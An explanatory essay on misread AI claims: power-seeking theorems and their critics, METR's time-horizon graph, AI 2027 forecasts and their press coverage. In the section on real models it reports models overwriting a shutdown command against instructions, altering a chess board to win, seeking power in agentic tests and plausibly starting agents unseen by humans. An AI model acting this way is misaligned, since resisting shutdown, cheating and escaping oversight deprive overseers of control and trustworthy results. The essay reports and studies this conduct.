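In the memo, Turner also borrows an argument from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope against predicting the results of training by counting possibilities. Suppose a network learns to add four-digit numbers from examples, and only ten sums are missing from its training data. Each answer could be any of 19,999 numbers, so there are about 10⁴³ ways to fill the gaps, and only one is right. Going by that count, we would expect the network to almost certainly fail on the missing sums. But real networks learn to add, because training strongly favours some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Belrose and Pope were arguing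 against the claim that training would probably produce AI systems that scheme against their developers. In a footnote, Turner extends the criticism to his own two papers on power-seeking, calling them "irrelevant counting arguments".

People who quote the memo can drop qualifiers too. Turner wrote that he was not claiming alignment is easy, and he excluded systems that developers deliberately train to act as autonomous agents. When a commenter asked about training a model for a very long time on varied tasks until it pursues outcomes in general, he agreed that this "could be a very bad idea". The exclusion matters more now that companies train and sell models as agents.

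### From optimal agents to trained ones

Two later papers try to relax the theorem's conditions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that agents don't need to be optimal, as long as changing some setting, such as the reward function, can redirect them from one outcome to another. Suppose a clumsy agent in the candy world reaches its best final state 60% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time. It waits 40% of the time if candy is best, and 80% of the time if chocolate or the hug is best. Four of the six reward functions therefore still make it more likely to wait than not. The paper removes the condition that readers most often object to, but its result is still a count of settings, and Turner included the paper in his later criticism.

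In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), the DeepMind researchers Krakovna and Kramar narrowed the count to goals that are consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, and assumed that the agent learns one of these. They proved that, under some simplifying assumptions, an agent in a new situation where it can shut down or avoid shutdown is likely to avoid it. For example, suppose the candy agent never reached any of the three final states in training. All six rows of the table are then consistent with the rewards it received, and if each is equally likely, it will wait with a probability of two-thirds.

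This answers the complaint that the original theorem ignores training. But the result depends on how likely each remaining goal is, and the addition example shows that such probabilities can be very unequal. Counting the goals that fit the data will overestimate the danger if training on thousands of obeyed instructions also teaches a model to accept shutdown in new situations. It could underestimate the danger if training instead teaches the model to finish its task whatever happens.

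### From useful to catastrophic

Even a perfect theorem about trained agents would leave a gap that the philosopher David Thorstad has examined. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, criticized the theorems themselves, and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people tend to run together:

1. Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
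2. Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
3. They are likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. So the second claim doesn't follow from the first. The third claim is much stronger still, since most people who want a salary don't want to rule the world. Thorstad argues that neither the theorems nor the leading informal arguments establish it.

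He is right about the original theorem. The agent is alone in the candy world, so it takes nothing from anyone by waiting. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that they did not yet formally understand "if, when, or why" power-seeking policies tend to disempower others.

Thorstad's evidence that AI systems will have suitable scruples is weaker. He asked GPT-4o, by now an old model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer that had to cure cancer as fast as possible, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognize a monstrous plan described to it, but not what a model will do in the middle of a long task when breaking a rule would help.

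The philosopher Christian Tarsney argues in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) that there is some truth in instrumental convergence, but that it may not help much in predicting what future AI systems do. He expects it to be more predictive if they have a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. That makes sense, because a little extra power may not be worth the effort or risk, but an agent with total control could achieve almost any goal.

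### Whether real models do it

The theorem is about optimal policies, so tests of trained models are separate evidence. The theorem would still be true if no trained model ever sought power, and a model that resists shutdown doesn't confirm it, since the model may have learned in training that finishing tasks gets rewarded. The EA Crux Project blurs this distinction when it lists test results under the theorem as a "theory transitioning to documented phenomenon".

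Some models have behaved this way in tests. Summerfield and colleagues describe one test in which models were told partway through a series of maths problems to shut themselves down. They sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when the researchers had told them not to. In another, models playing chess against a strong program occasionally altered the board in their favour, especially after being told they couldn't win by normal play.

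More recent tests with less prompting find the behaviour less often. In *SysAdmin* (2026), researchers gave models system-administration tasks, and an automated judge found power-seeking in 1.82% of the tasks. Human evaluators and the judge agreed on 40 cases of power-seeking and disagreed on 11. The behaviour was easy to detect when researchers explicitly directed models to seek power, so the low rate doesn't seem to be due to the test being unable to detect it.

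*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models that operated a computer through its command line, on tasks where breaking an instruction could be useful. The tests varied conditions such as whether anyone was monitoring the model and whether the task could be finished honestly. Violations were rare across the 1,680 runs, but they occurred in most of the models. Two Gemini models accounted for 66.3% of the violations, and three tasks accounted for 84.9%. An average rate for "AI" would hide most of this variation.

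Training can also raise or lower the rate. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested the open model OLMo-3 at different points in its training for behaviour such as self-preservation, acquiring resources, deception and resisting oversight. The rate was 25.0% before reinforcement learning, rose to 46.1% after about 200 steps, and fell to 11.8% by the end. Preliminary results for the version with 32 billion parameters also show a fall, from 35.5% to 22.4%. Whether reinforcement learning appears to increase or decrease power-seeking can therefore depend on when the model is tested.

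## What does METR's time-horizon graph measure, and what is it taken to show?

People can also cite test results without the conditions they depend on. The best-known example is a graph from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. It shows that the length of software tasks AI models can manage has risen steeply for years. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), optimists cite the graph as evidence that AI able to do most skilled work is close, and people worried about safety cite it as evidence of approaching catastrophe. Some chief executives have changed strategy because AI might eventually replace whole departments. But METR did not measure how many jobs AI could replace or how likely it is to take over the world.

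### From timed tasks to a curve

METR uses self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can mark. It pays skilled people to do them as fast as they can and averages the times of those who succeed. Some tasks have no reliable human times, so METR uses expert estimates or times from quality checks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It then runs each AI model six times on every task.

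Models succeed more often on tasks that people finish quickly. For each model, METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to its successes and failures, which gives

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The curve depends on the logarithm of t, so going from one hour to two matters as much as going from ten to twenty.

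OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. The forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) puts its 80% horizon at only 25 minutes. We can calculate the rest of the curve from these two points. At 80%, success is four times as likely as failure, so (25/137)^b must equal 1/4, which makes b, the steepness of the curve, about 0.81.

| Time a person needs | Chance that GPT-5 succeeds |
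|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours | 39% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

On this curve, GPT-5 would complete about a quarter of eight-hour tasks, which are more than three times as long as its horizon. The horizon is therefore not the longest task a model can do, although Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes it as the longest just before giving the correct method.

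A model's chance of success on individual tasks near its 50% time horizon can be far from 50%. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's graph plots each model's horizon against its release date. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or a little more than tripled every year. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) adds that the doubling time may have shortened to four months in 2024.

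### The misreadings Kwa lists

Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, wrote a note for METR about the misinterpretations he often sees. The horizon measures how much human labour a model can replace half the time, but people often take it to be the length of time an AI can work alone. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go and need to look up less.

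Kwa also thinks people overstate the precision of the numbers. METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa says he has no idea whether the "true" figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than three and a half doublings above the bottom, or over two years of progress at the original pace. According to Understanding AI, METR's David Rein wrote that he and his colleagues are serious when they call the result "extremely noisy".

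The long-run trend is much more certain than any one point on it. Six years at seven months per doubling is about ten doublings. An error of up to a factor of two in the latest model's horizon would add or remove at most one doubling, so the doubling time would still be between 6.4 and 7.7 months. Kwa therefore considers the slope one of the paper's most important results, and sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the last one.

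The number also applies only to the kind of task METR tested. When METR looked at other fields, it found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, but they were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where a model has to use a computer by looking at the screen. A model with a two-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of one to three minutes on such tasks. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

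Finally, a model can't necessarily be trusted with every task shorter than its horizon. GPT-5 would fail about a third of one-hour tasks. That may be acceptable when a person can check the result quickly, but Kwa says that some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. The formula above would put GPT-5's 99% horizon at about half a minute, but that figure is unreliable. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon properly would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, with hardly any faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

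He adds that doubling the horizon doesn't double how much work people can automate. A better model may need help half as often, but it will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take longer to sort out.

### How the caveats disappear

METR stated most of these conditions in its own publications. Gary Marcus criticised the 2025 graph in *The latest AI scaling graph* but acknowledged that the paper did not claim its findings applied to tasks in general. The social media posts he saw made that claim, and none considered that progress on software might not carry over to everything else.

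News reports have shortened the claim in other ways. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) credits METR with finding that AI is "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. The length of the tasks doubles, but the success rate rises much more slowly. If GPT-5's horizon doubled and its curve kept the same shape, its chance of completing a four-hour task would rise from 39% to 53%. The headline of Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, leaves out the 50% success rate, though it does warn that AI still fails at judgement.

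Faisal also says that the original graph showed a doubling every four months, as does Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but the paper's main figure was seven months. Faisal gives the latest doubling time as 3.6 months, so his readers could easily conclude that the pace had hardly changed, when it is nearly twice as fast as the original trend.

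In February 2026, MIT Technology Review published an article by Grace Huckins about this problem, "This is the most misunderstood graph in AI". Kwa told the magazine that he expected the caveats to be lost in the hype whatever METR did. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes Sydney Von Arx, another METR employee, as saying in the same article that people read too much into the graph in many ways. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) recommends the article as "particularly nuanced".

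A machine-made summary that lists the MIT Technology Review article as its only source then got the graph wrong. AInauten News' *This is the most misunderstood graph in AI* describes it as a bar chart that counts the "autonomous replication and hacking tasks" each model can complete, and doesn't mention human working time. Another summary, *MIT Review Explains AI's Most Misunderstood Graph* (2026), is instead about the benchmark charts that companies publish with each new model, and warns against overinterpreting small percentage gains.

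### Objections to the measure itself

Some critics understand the graph but still doubt that it measures what matters, partly because of the tasks. The original paper used only about 170, and they were much tidier than most work, with clear instructions, no colleagues to consult and an automatic test at the end. AI companies train their models on tasks of this kind because a computer can reward the right answers. Kwa accepts that this probably makes models look more capable on a benchmark than they are. METR could avoid the problem entirely only by building more realistic tasks than the companies do.

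In METR's tests, models did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer, rather than someone who already knows the project, could do in two hours.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the graph with data from inside AI companies. Naam estimates METR horizons for current models from their scores on a broader index of AI capabilities. At an 80% success rate, his estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found on its own employees' tasks, and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a good reason not to apply METR's numbers to everyday research work, but it doesn't show that METR's chart is wrong, because METR itself expects horizons to differ between kinds of work by several orders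 of magnitude.

Naam's other finding would be harder for METR to answer. He says that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's graph predict. When people worry that its tasks are too narrow, METR usually replies that other domains show different levels but similar trends. If the trend on real work is also slower, the graph is a poor guide to when AI will be able to do that work. Four months of data from one company is too little to settle this.

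Critics have also questioned METR's estimates of how long the tasks take people. METR's testers are skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. The best engineers at AI companies would be faster. Few people attempted each task, so the method of averaging matters. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, METR's geometric mean gives two hours, while an ordinary average gives two and a half. Kwa says ordinary averages would make the times about 25% longer overall. METR also ignores failed attempts, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length.

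The forum user ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that counting failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which supports Kwa's view that the slope is more reliable than the individual numbers.

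The slope could still be wrong in two ways. First, METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and hide some of the recent progress. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR. Second, most of the longer tasks have only estimated times, a point Kwa credits to his colleague Tom Cunningham. If those estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

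A deeper objection, which the computer scientist Inioluwa Deborah Raji raised in MIT Technology Review, is that a longer task isn't necessarily harder. Copying out a phone book takes a long time but requires no skill. METR excludes such cases by counting only tasks that can't easily be split up, so it treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as separate one-hour tasks. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals another fault. But even among real programming jobs, longer ones aren't always harder. OpenAI found that the price of a job on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance software jobs, did not predict whether a model could do it. The price should roughly reflect the hours involved, and Kwa says he still doesn't know why it didn't predict success.

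*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested the assumption on the kind of tasks METR uses, with results from 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Difficulty for the models rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model family improving at a constant rate would seem to improve quickly through that range and then slow down. This effect can't explain the rapid growth since 2025, because OpenAI's o3 already had a horizon of about 110 minutes that spring.

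Researchers also disagree about how suddenly AI could take over a given task. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) interprets METR's work as evidence that models can go from almost never to almost always succeeding within a few years, and disputes that such surges are typical. Based on GPT-5's curve, raising the success rate on tasks of a given length from 10% to 90% takes nearly eight doublings of the time horizon, which is about four and a half years at seven months per doubling, or a little over two years at the recent pace. Whether this counts as a surge is partly subjective, and the calculation covers only software tasks like METR's.

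### The graph at the end of 2026

METR has had to keep adding harder tasks. In January 2026 it released a revised set, Time Horizon 1.1. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, METR added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones, and the estimated growth in time horizons rose from about threefold to about tenfold a year. METR (2026) recalculated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models, and most of the new figures fell within the old confidence intervals.

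Within months the new set was also nearly too easy to measure the best models. To place a model's 50% point, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as ones it completes. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, so METR had few tasks left that could show the model's limit. In May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to the graph, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

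METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and used tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. Faisal, citing the news site The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and she thought there was about a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By March, she considered her forecasts for software much too conservative.

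If a working week is 40 hours, two more doublings would bring the horizon to roughly a working month, which METR's original trend projected for 2030. At 3.6 months per doubling, those two doublings would take a little over seven months. It is less clear what a horizon of a month or more would mean, because most projects of that length involve other people, and when Kwa wrote his note, none of METR's tasks included back-and-forth with a person. He says there is therefore no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace an employee completely, or could replace only an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager.

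METR now relies on several kinds of evidence besides the graph. It has run a controlled trial with software developers and published an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For its first Frontier Risk Report, described in its *Progress Report* (2026), METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded that AI agents inside these companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a small group of agents running without humans knowing.

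The November update also tested work that a computer can't easily mark. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tests and wasn't surprised by the results. Faisal's summary that no model "cleared the bar" on judgement leaves out how much the models have improved. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects that trends on tasks like these will remain hard to establish.

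## Did the authors of AI 2027 predict superintelligence in 2027?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used METR's time horizons in one of the models behind AI 2027, a scenario it published in April 2025. The scenario describes how AI could reach superintelligence by about the end of 2027. In January 2026, several news outlets reported that its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his date for AI destroying humanity later. His forecasts had moved later, but even when the scenario came out, he thought AGI would more likely than not arrive after 2027, although he considered 2027 the single most likely year.

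### The scenario and what its authors believed

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. Its AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at programming to speed up AI research, and they pass the human level around the middle of the year. China steals the leading American model, and the race between the two countries leads both to cut corners on safety. The scenario has two endings, one in which AI wipes out humanity around 2030 and one that is more hopeful.

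Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, began the first draft in January 2024, when his median forecast for AGI was 2027. By February 2025, his median had moved to 2028. In *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch announcement on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander explained that the team kept the story in 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's mode, the single year he considered most likely, and "because it would be annoying to change". Another author, the forecaster Eli Lifland, had a median of 2031. Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there is roughly a one in five chance that events move at least that quickly.

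Lifland was a little vaguer about the mode in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), saying that nearly everyone on the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to it. He also said that a story made up of the most likely event at each point might not have enough crazy things in it. If twenty independent surprises each have a 10% chance of happening, such a story would contain none of them, because each is more likely not to happen. But on average two would happen, and the chance of none is only 12%.

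### The reports of January 2026

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model with later dates, which led to news stories. The group then published a correction that sorted the errors in five outlets' coverage.

| Outlet | Implied the authors were confident about 2027 | Compared the old mode with a new median or similar figure | Took Lifland's settings for Kokotajlo's view |
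|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Daily Mirror | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent | | Yes | Yes |
| Washington Post | | Yes | Yes |
| Inc | Yes | | |

Inc's version was the furthest from the original. Sheridan (2026), in *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027*, began with "Daniel Kokotajlo predicted the end of the world would happen in April 2027." In Alexander's summary, a misaligned AI could move against humans in 2030 at the earliest, and it does so in only one of the two endings. Sheridan also wrote that Kokotajlo now expected superintelligence in 2034. That seems to be the figure the group's website showed by default, using Lifland's settings, so Inc probably belongs in the last column too.

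The Guardian's story, which the Irish Examiner also ran as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, correctly called AI 2027 a scenario. But it opened by saying that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom", as if the scenario had been his forecast.

The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* was more careful, and the correction seems a little harsh on it. It described 2027 as the "most likely year" for AI to automate coding, as the authors did. It attributed the 2034 date to the group's model, gave Kokotajlo's own forecast as around 2030, and quoted him as saying that the group's timelines were already longer than 2027 at publication. However, it didn't say that the 2034 date depended on Lifland's settings. It also reported a delay of about three years, although its dates for superintelligence, 2027 and 2034, are seven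 years apart.

Mixing up these numbers can make a change of mind look much larger than it was. Suppose a reporter compares Kokotajlo's April 2025 mode for AGI (2027) with Lifland's January 2026 median (January 2035). If we count a year given without a month as its midpoint, the forecast seems to have moved back by seven and a half years. But one of those years is the gap between Kokotajlo's mode and his median, and three are the gap between his median and Lifland's. Only the remaining three and a half years reflect a change of mind, by Lifland. Kokotajlo's own median moved back about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030.

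The group produced the website's default date by setting every number in the model to its median and running the model once. That date was not quite a median either, because the median of many runs with varied numbers can be different. For example, suppose a project has two independent stages, each with a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking five. The median for each stage is one year, so a single run using the medians gives a total of two years. But the chance that both stages take one year is only 36%, and the median for the whole project is six years.

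The AI Futures Project accepted some of the blame, saying it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. A note on the website explained whose settings the default used, but the group has since switched the default to Kokotajlo's to avoid confusion.

### How the presentation invited the misreading

People were reading the scenario as a forecast for 2027 long before the new model came out. In May 2025 the New York Times ran *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025) under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination".

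*AI 2027* depicted superintelligence in 2027, but its authors' medians were "somewhat longer", and they described the scenario as "something like our mode". This crucial qualifier was in the first footnote, which *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* quotes. The introduction also said that the scenario was one of many possible futures. Still, it was natural to read *AI 2027* as a prediction for that year, because the year was in the title, and the text called the scenario a "best guess" about what the impact of superhuman AI might look like and gave "predictive accuracy" as the goal.

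Alexander's announcement was clearer, but someone could quote one long paragraph of it word for word and still give the wrong idea of what the team believed. In that paragraph, he describes what "we think" will happen, including an intelligence explosion in 2027. In the next, he asks whether the team really expects things to move so fast and answers, "Sort of no".

On 22 November 2025 the authors added a paragraph to the introduction, explaining that they didn't know when AGI would arrive and that 2027 had been the single year they thought most likely. They should have included this from the start, but reporters who opened the scenario's page in January could have seen it.

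### titotal's criticism of the model

Some critics understood that 2027 was not the median forecast but thought the research was too weak to support the scenario. A computational physicist who posts online as titotal examined the model for predicting when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. A superhuman coder is, roughly, an AI that can do an AI company's programming much faster and more cheaply than people can.

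One of the model's two methods starts from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, which doubles after 4.5 months. In one version, every later doubling also takes 4.5 months. In another, to which the forecasters gave a probability of roughly 40%, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings is then

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

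This never exceeds 45 months, however large n is. The formula therefore gives an infinite time horizon in less than four years, whatever the starting horizon. Lifland assumed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years. The table shows how long the two versions take to reach that horizon if a working year is 2,000 hours. It leaves out the model's other adjustments.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Time if doublings stay the same length | Time if each is 10% shorter |
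|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52.1 | 234 months | 45 months |

In the accelerating version, starting from a horizon 60 billion times shorter delays the superhuman coder by only eight months. As titotal acknowledged, a formula that eventually breaks down can still be useful for a few years. But the assumed 10% largely determines the forecast here, and the forecasters treated it as certain.

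titotal also found their reasons for expecting acceleration weak. One was that companies now release models sooner after training them. But if companies used to wait longer, the older models were ready earlier than their release dates suggest, so progress between them and the newest models was slower than it looks. Lifland agreed to remove that argument.

The forecasters paid titotal $500 for finding bugs and mistakes. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, they disagreed with most of the criticisms and said that the problems together did not make the model bad. In an earlier, shorter reply, they had said that superhuman coders by 2027 remained a serious possibility. This modest claim could be true even if the model is poor.

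Kokotajlo has also explained that the date in the story came from his earlier median estimate, which he based on general arguments and a cruder model, and that the published timeline model served mostly as a check. So titotal's criticism does less damage to the scenario than it might seem to, but the published model also gave the scenario less support than readers probably assumed when they saw it presented as supporting research.

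The group later moved closer to titotal's view. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that forecasting from time horizons has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon would be enough to automate coding, and people disagree so much about how far the trend will accelerate that they can get vastly different dates.

Another critic accuses AI 2027 of overstating the papers it cites. The scenario says that AI self-improvement "for general intelligence" had already seen minor successes, and links to a 2018 paper. That paper tested its method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and left a convincing demonstration on complex real-world tasks to future work. The critic is right that the link doesn't support the phrase "general intelligence". The scenario also says the method works much more broadly by 2027, but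 that is a guess about the future, which no 2018 paper could have confirmed. The critic says AI 2027 contains many such errors, but this one example doesn't show how common they are.

### How 2025 compared with the scenario

AI 2027 contains many specific predictions, so its authors could check them. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on track. They added in July that newer data put the pace nearer 75%, and in August the group gave a range of 70% to 90%.

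The results behind the average vary widely. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. But OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. OpenAI was valued at $500 billion in October 2025, while valuations in the scenario reached that level in June.

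The grade also depends on how the authors calculated it. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%, but they considered this a worse measure. Coding time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from their 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve they first published, which contained an error. They graded their own work, but published a spreadsheet with all the numerical predictions and results.

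In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, between 1.75 and 2.75 years after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen between 2.7 and 4.2 years after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved the estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Kokotajlo and Lifland expected events to move more slowly than in the scenario, so a pace below 100% doesn't mean their forecasts were wrong. In the scenario, AI passes the human level about 2.25 years after publication. AGI would arrive at Kokotajlo's median date, mid-2028, if progress ran at 69% of the scenario's pace, and at Lifland's, 2031, if it ran at 36%. On this crude measure, 2025 went roughly as Kokotajlo expected and considerably faster than Lifland expected.

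### Forecasts in both directions

The January headlines covered one of many changes in the two men's forecasts. The AI Futures Project's correction and later updates give each man's median for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The earliest figures are rough reconstructions from what the men said at the time.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
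|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| End of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (AI 2027 published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Lifland moved his median forecast 29 years earlier between 2021 and the publication of AI 2027, so the delay that made the news was small by comparison. He moved it by two years in the summer of 2025, partly because of corrections to the timeline model that titotal had criticised.

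In April 2026 the forecasts shifted back towards earlier dates. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) focused on the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

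METR's revised tasks and the newest models had shown faster growth, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one. Cutting the requirement to a third removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new rate. The change therefore came partly from new measurements and partly from his judgement about what they meant.

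By August the group had added two methods that don't rely on time horizons. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at these companies. The simplest version assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift needed for an automated coder at 20. The quantity that doubles therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

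log₂(19) × 5 = 4.25 × 5 ≈ 21 months,

or until about May 2028. The present uplift is hard to measure, and the date depends on it. A METR study with developers found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was probably too low, while Anthropic's staff survey gave an average of 4. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers unchanged, an uplift of 1.2 would put the automated coder in spring 2029, and an uplift of 4 would put it in autumn 2027.

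The group combined all three methods in a fuller model to produce its August forecasts for the automated coder.

| Forecaster | 10% likely by | Median | 90% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These forecasts assume that companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible, a condition that headline writers could easily leave out. The ranges are also very wide. Lifland, for example, thought there was a 10% chance that the automated coder would not exist by late 2070.

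In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. A company would choose such a system over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. This forecast doesn't make the January headlines accurate, because they misreported what the authors had believed in April 2025.

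## Which other AI claims became slogans, and in which direction did they err?

AI 2027 gave an early date with less certainty than the January headlines suggested. People have also shortened claims in ways that make AI look weaker than the evidence showed, and they have distorted some claims first in one direction and then in the other. Four well-known examples concern jobs, programmers' speed, the share of code that AI writes, and open problems in mathematics.

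### "47% of jobs will go"

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne tried to estimate how many American jobs computers could do. They started with a government database of 903 occupations and reduced it to 702 by merging some and dropping those with missing data. Together with a group of machine-learning researchers, they hand-labelled the 70 they felt most confident about. An occupation got a 1 if existing equipment could do all its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not.

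They then trained a statistical model to predict the labels from nine ratings of what an occupation demands, such as manual dexterity, originality and negotiation. The model scored every occupation between 0 and 1. They called occupations scoring above 0.7 high risk, and those occupations accounted for 47% of employment, or about 65 million jobs.

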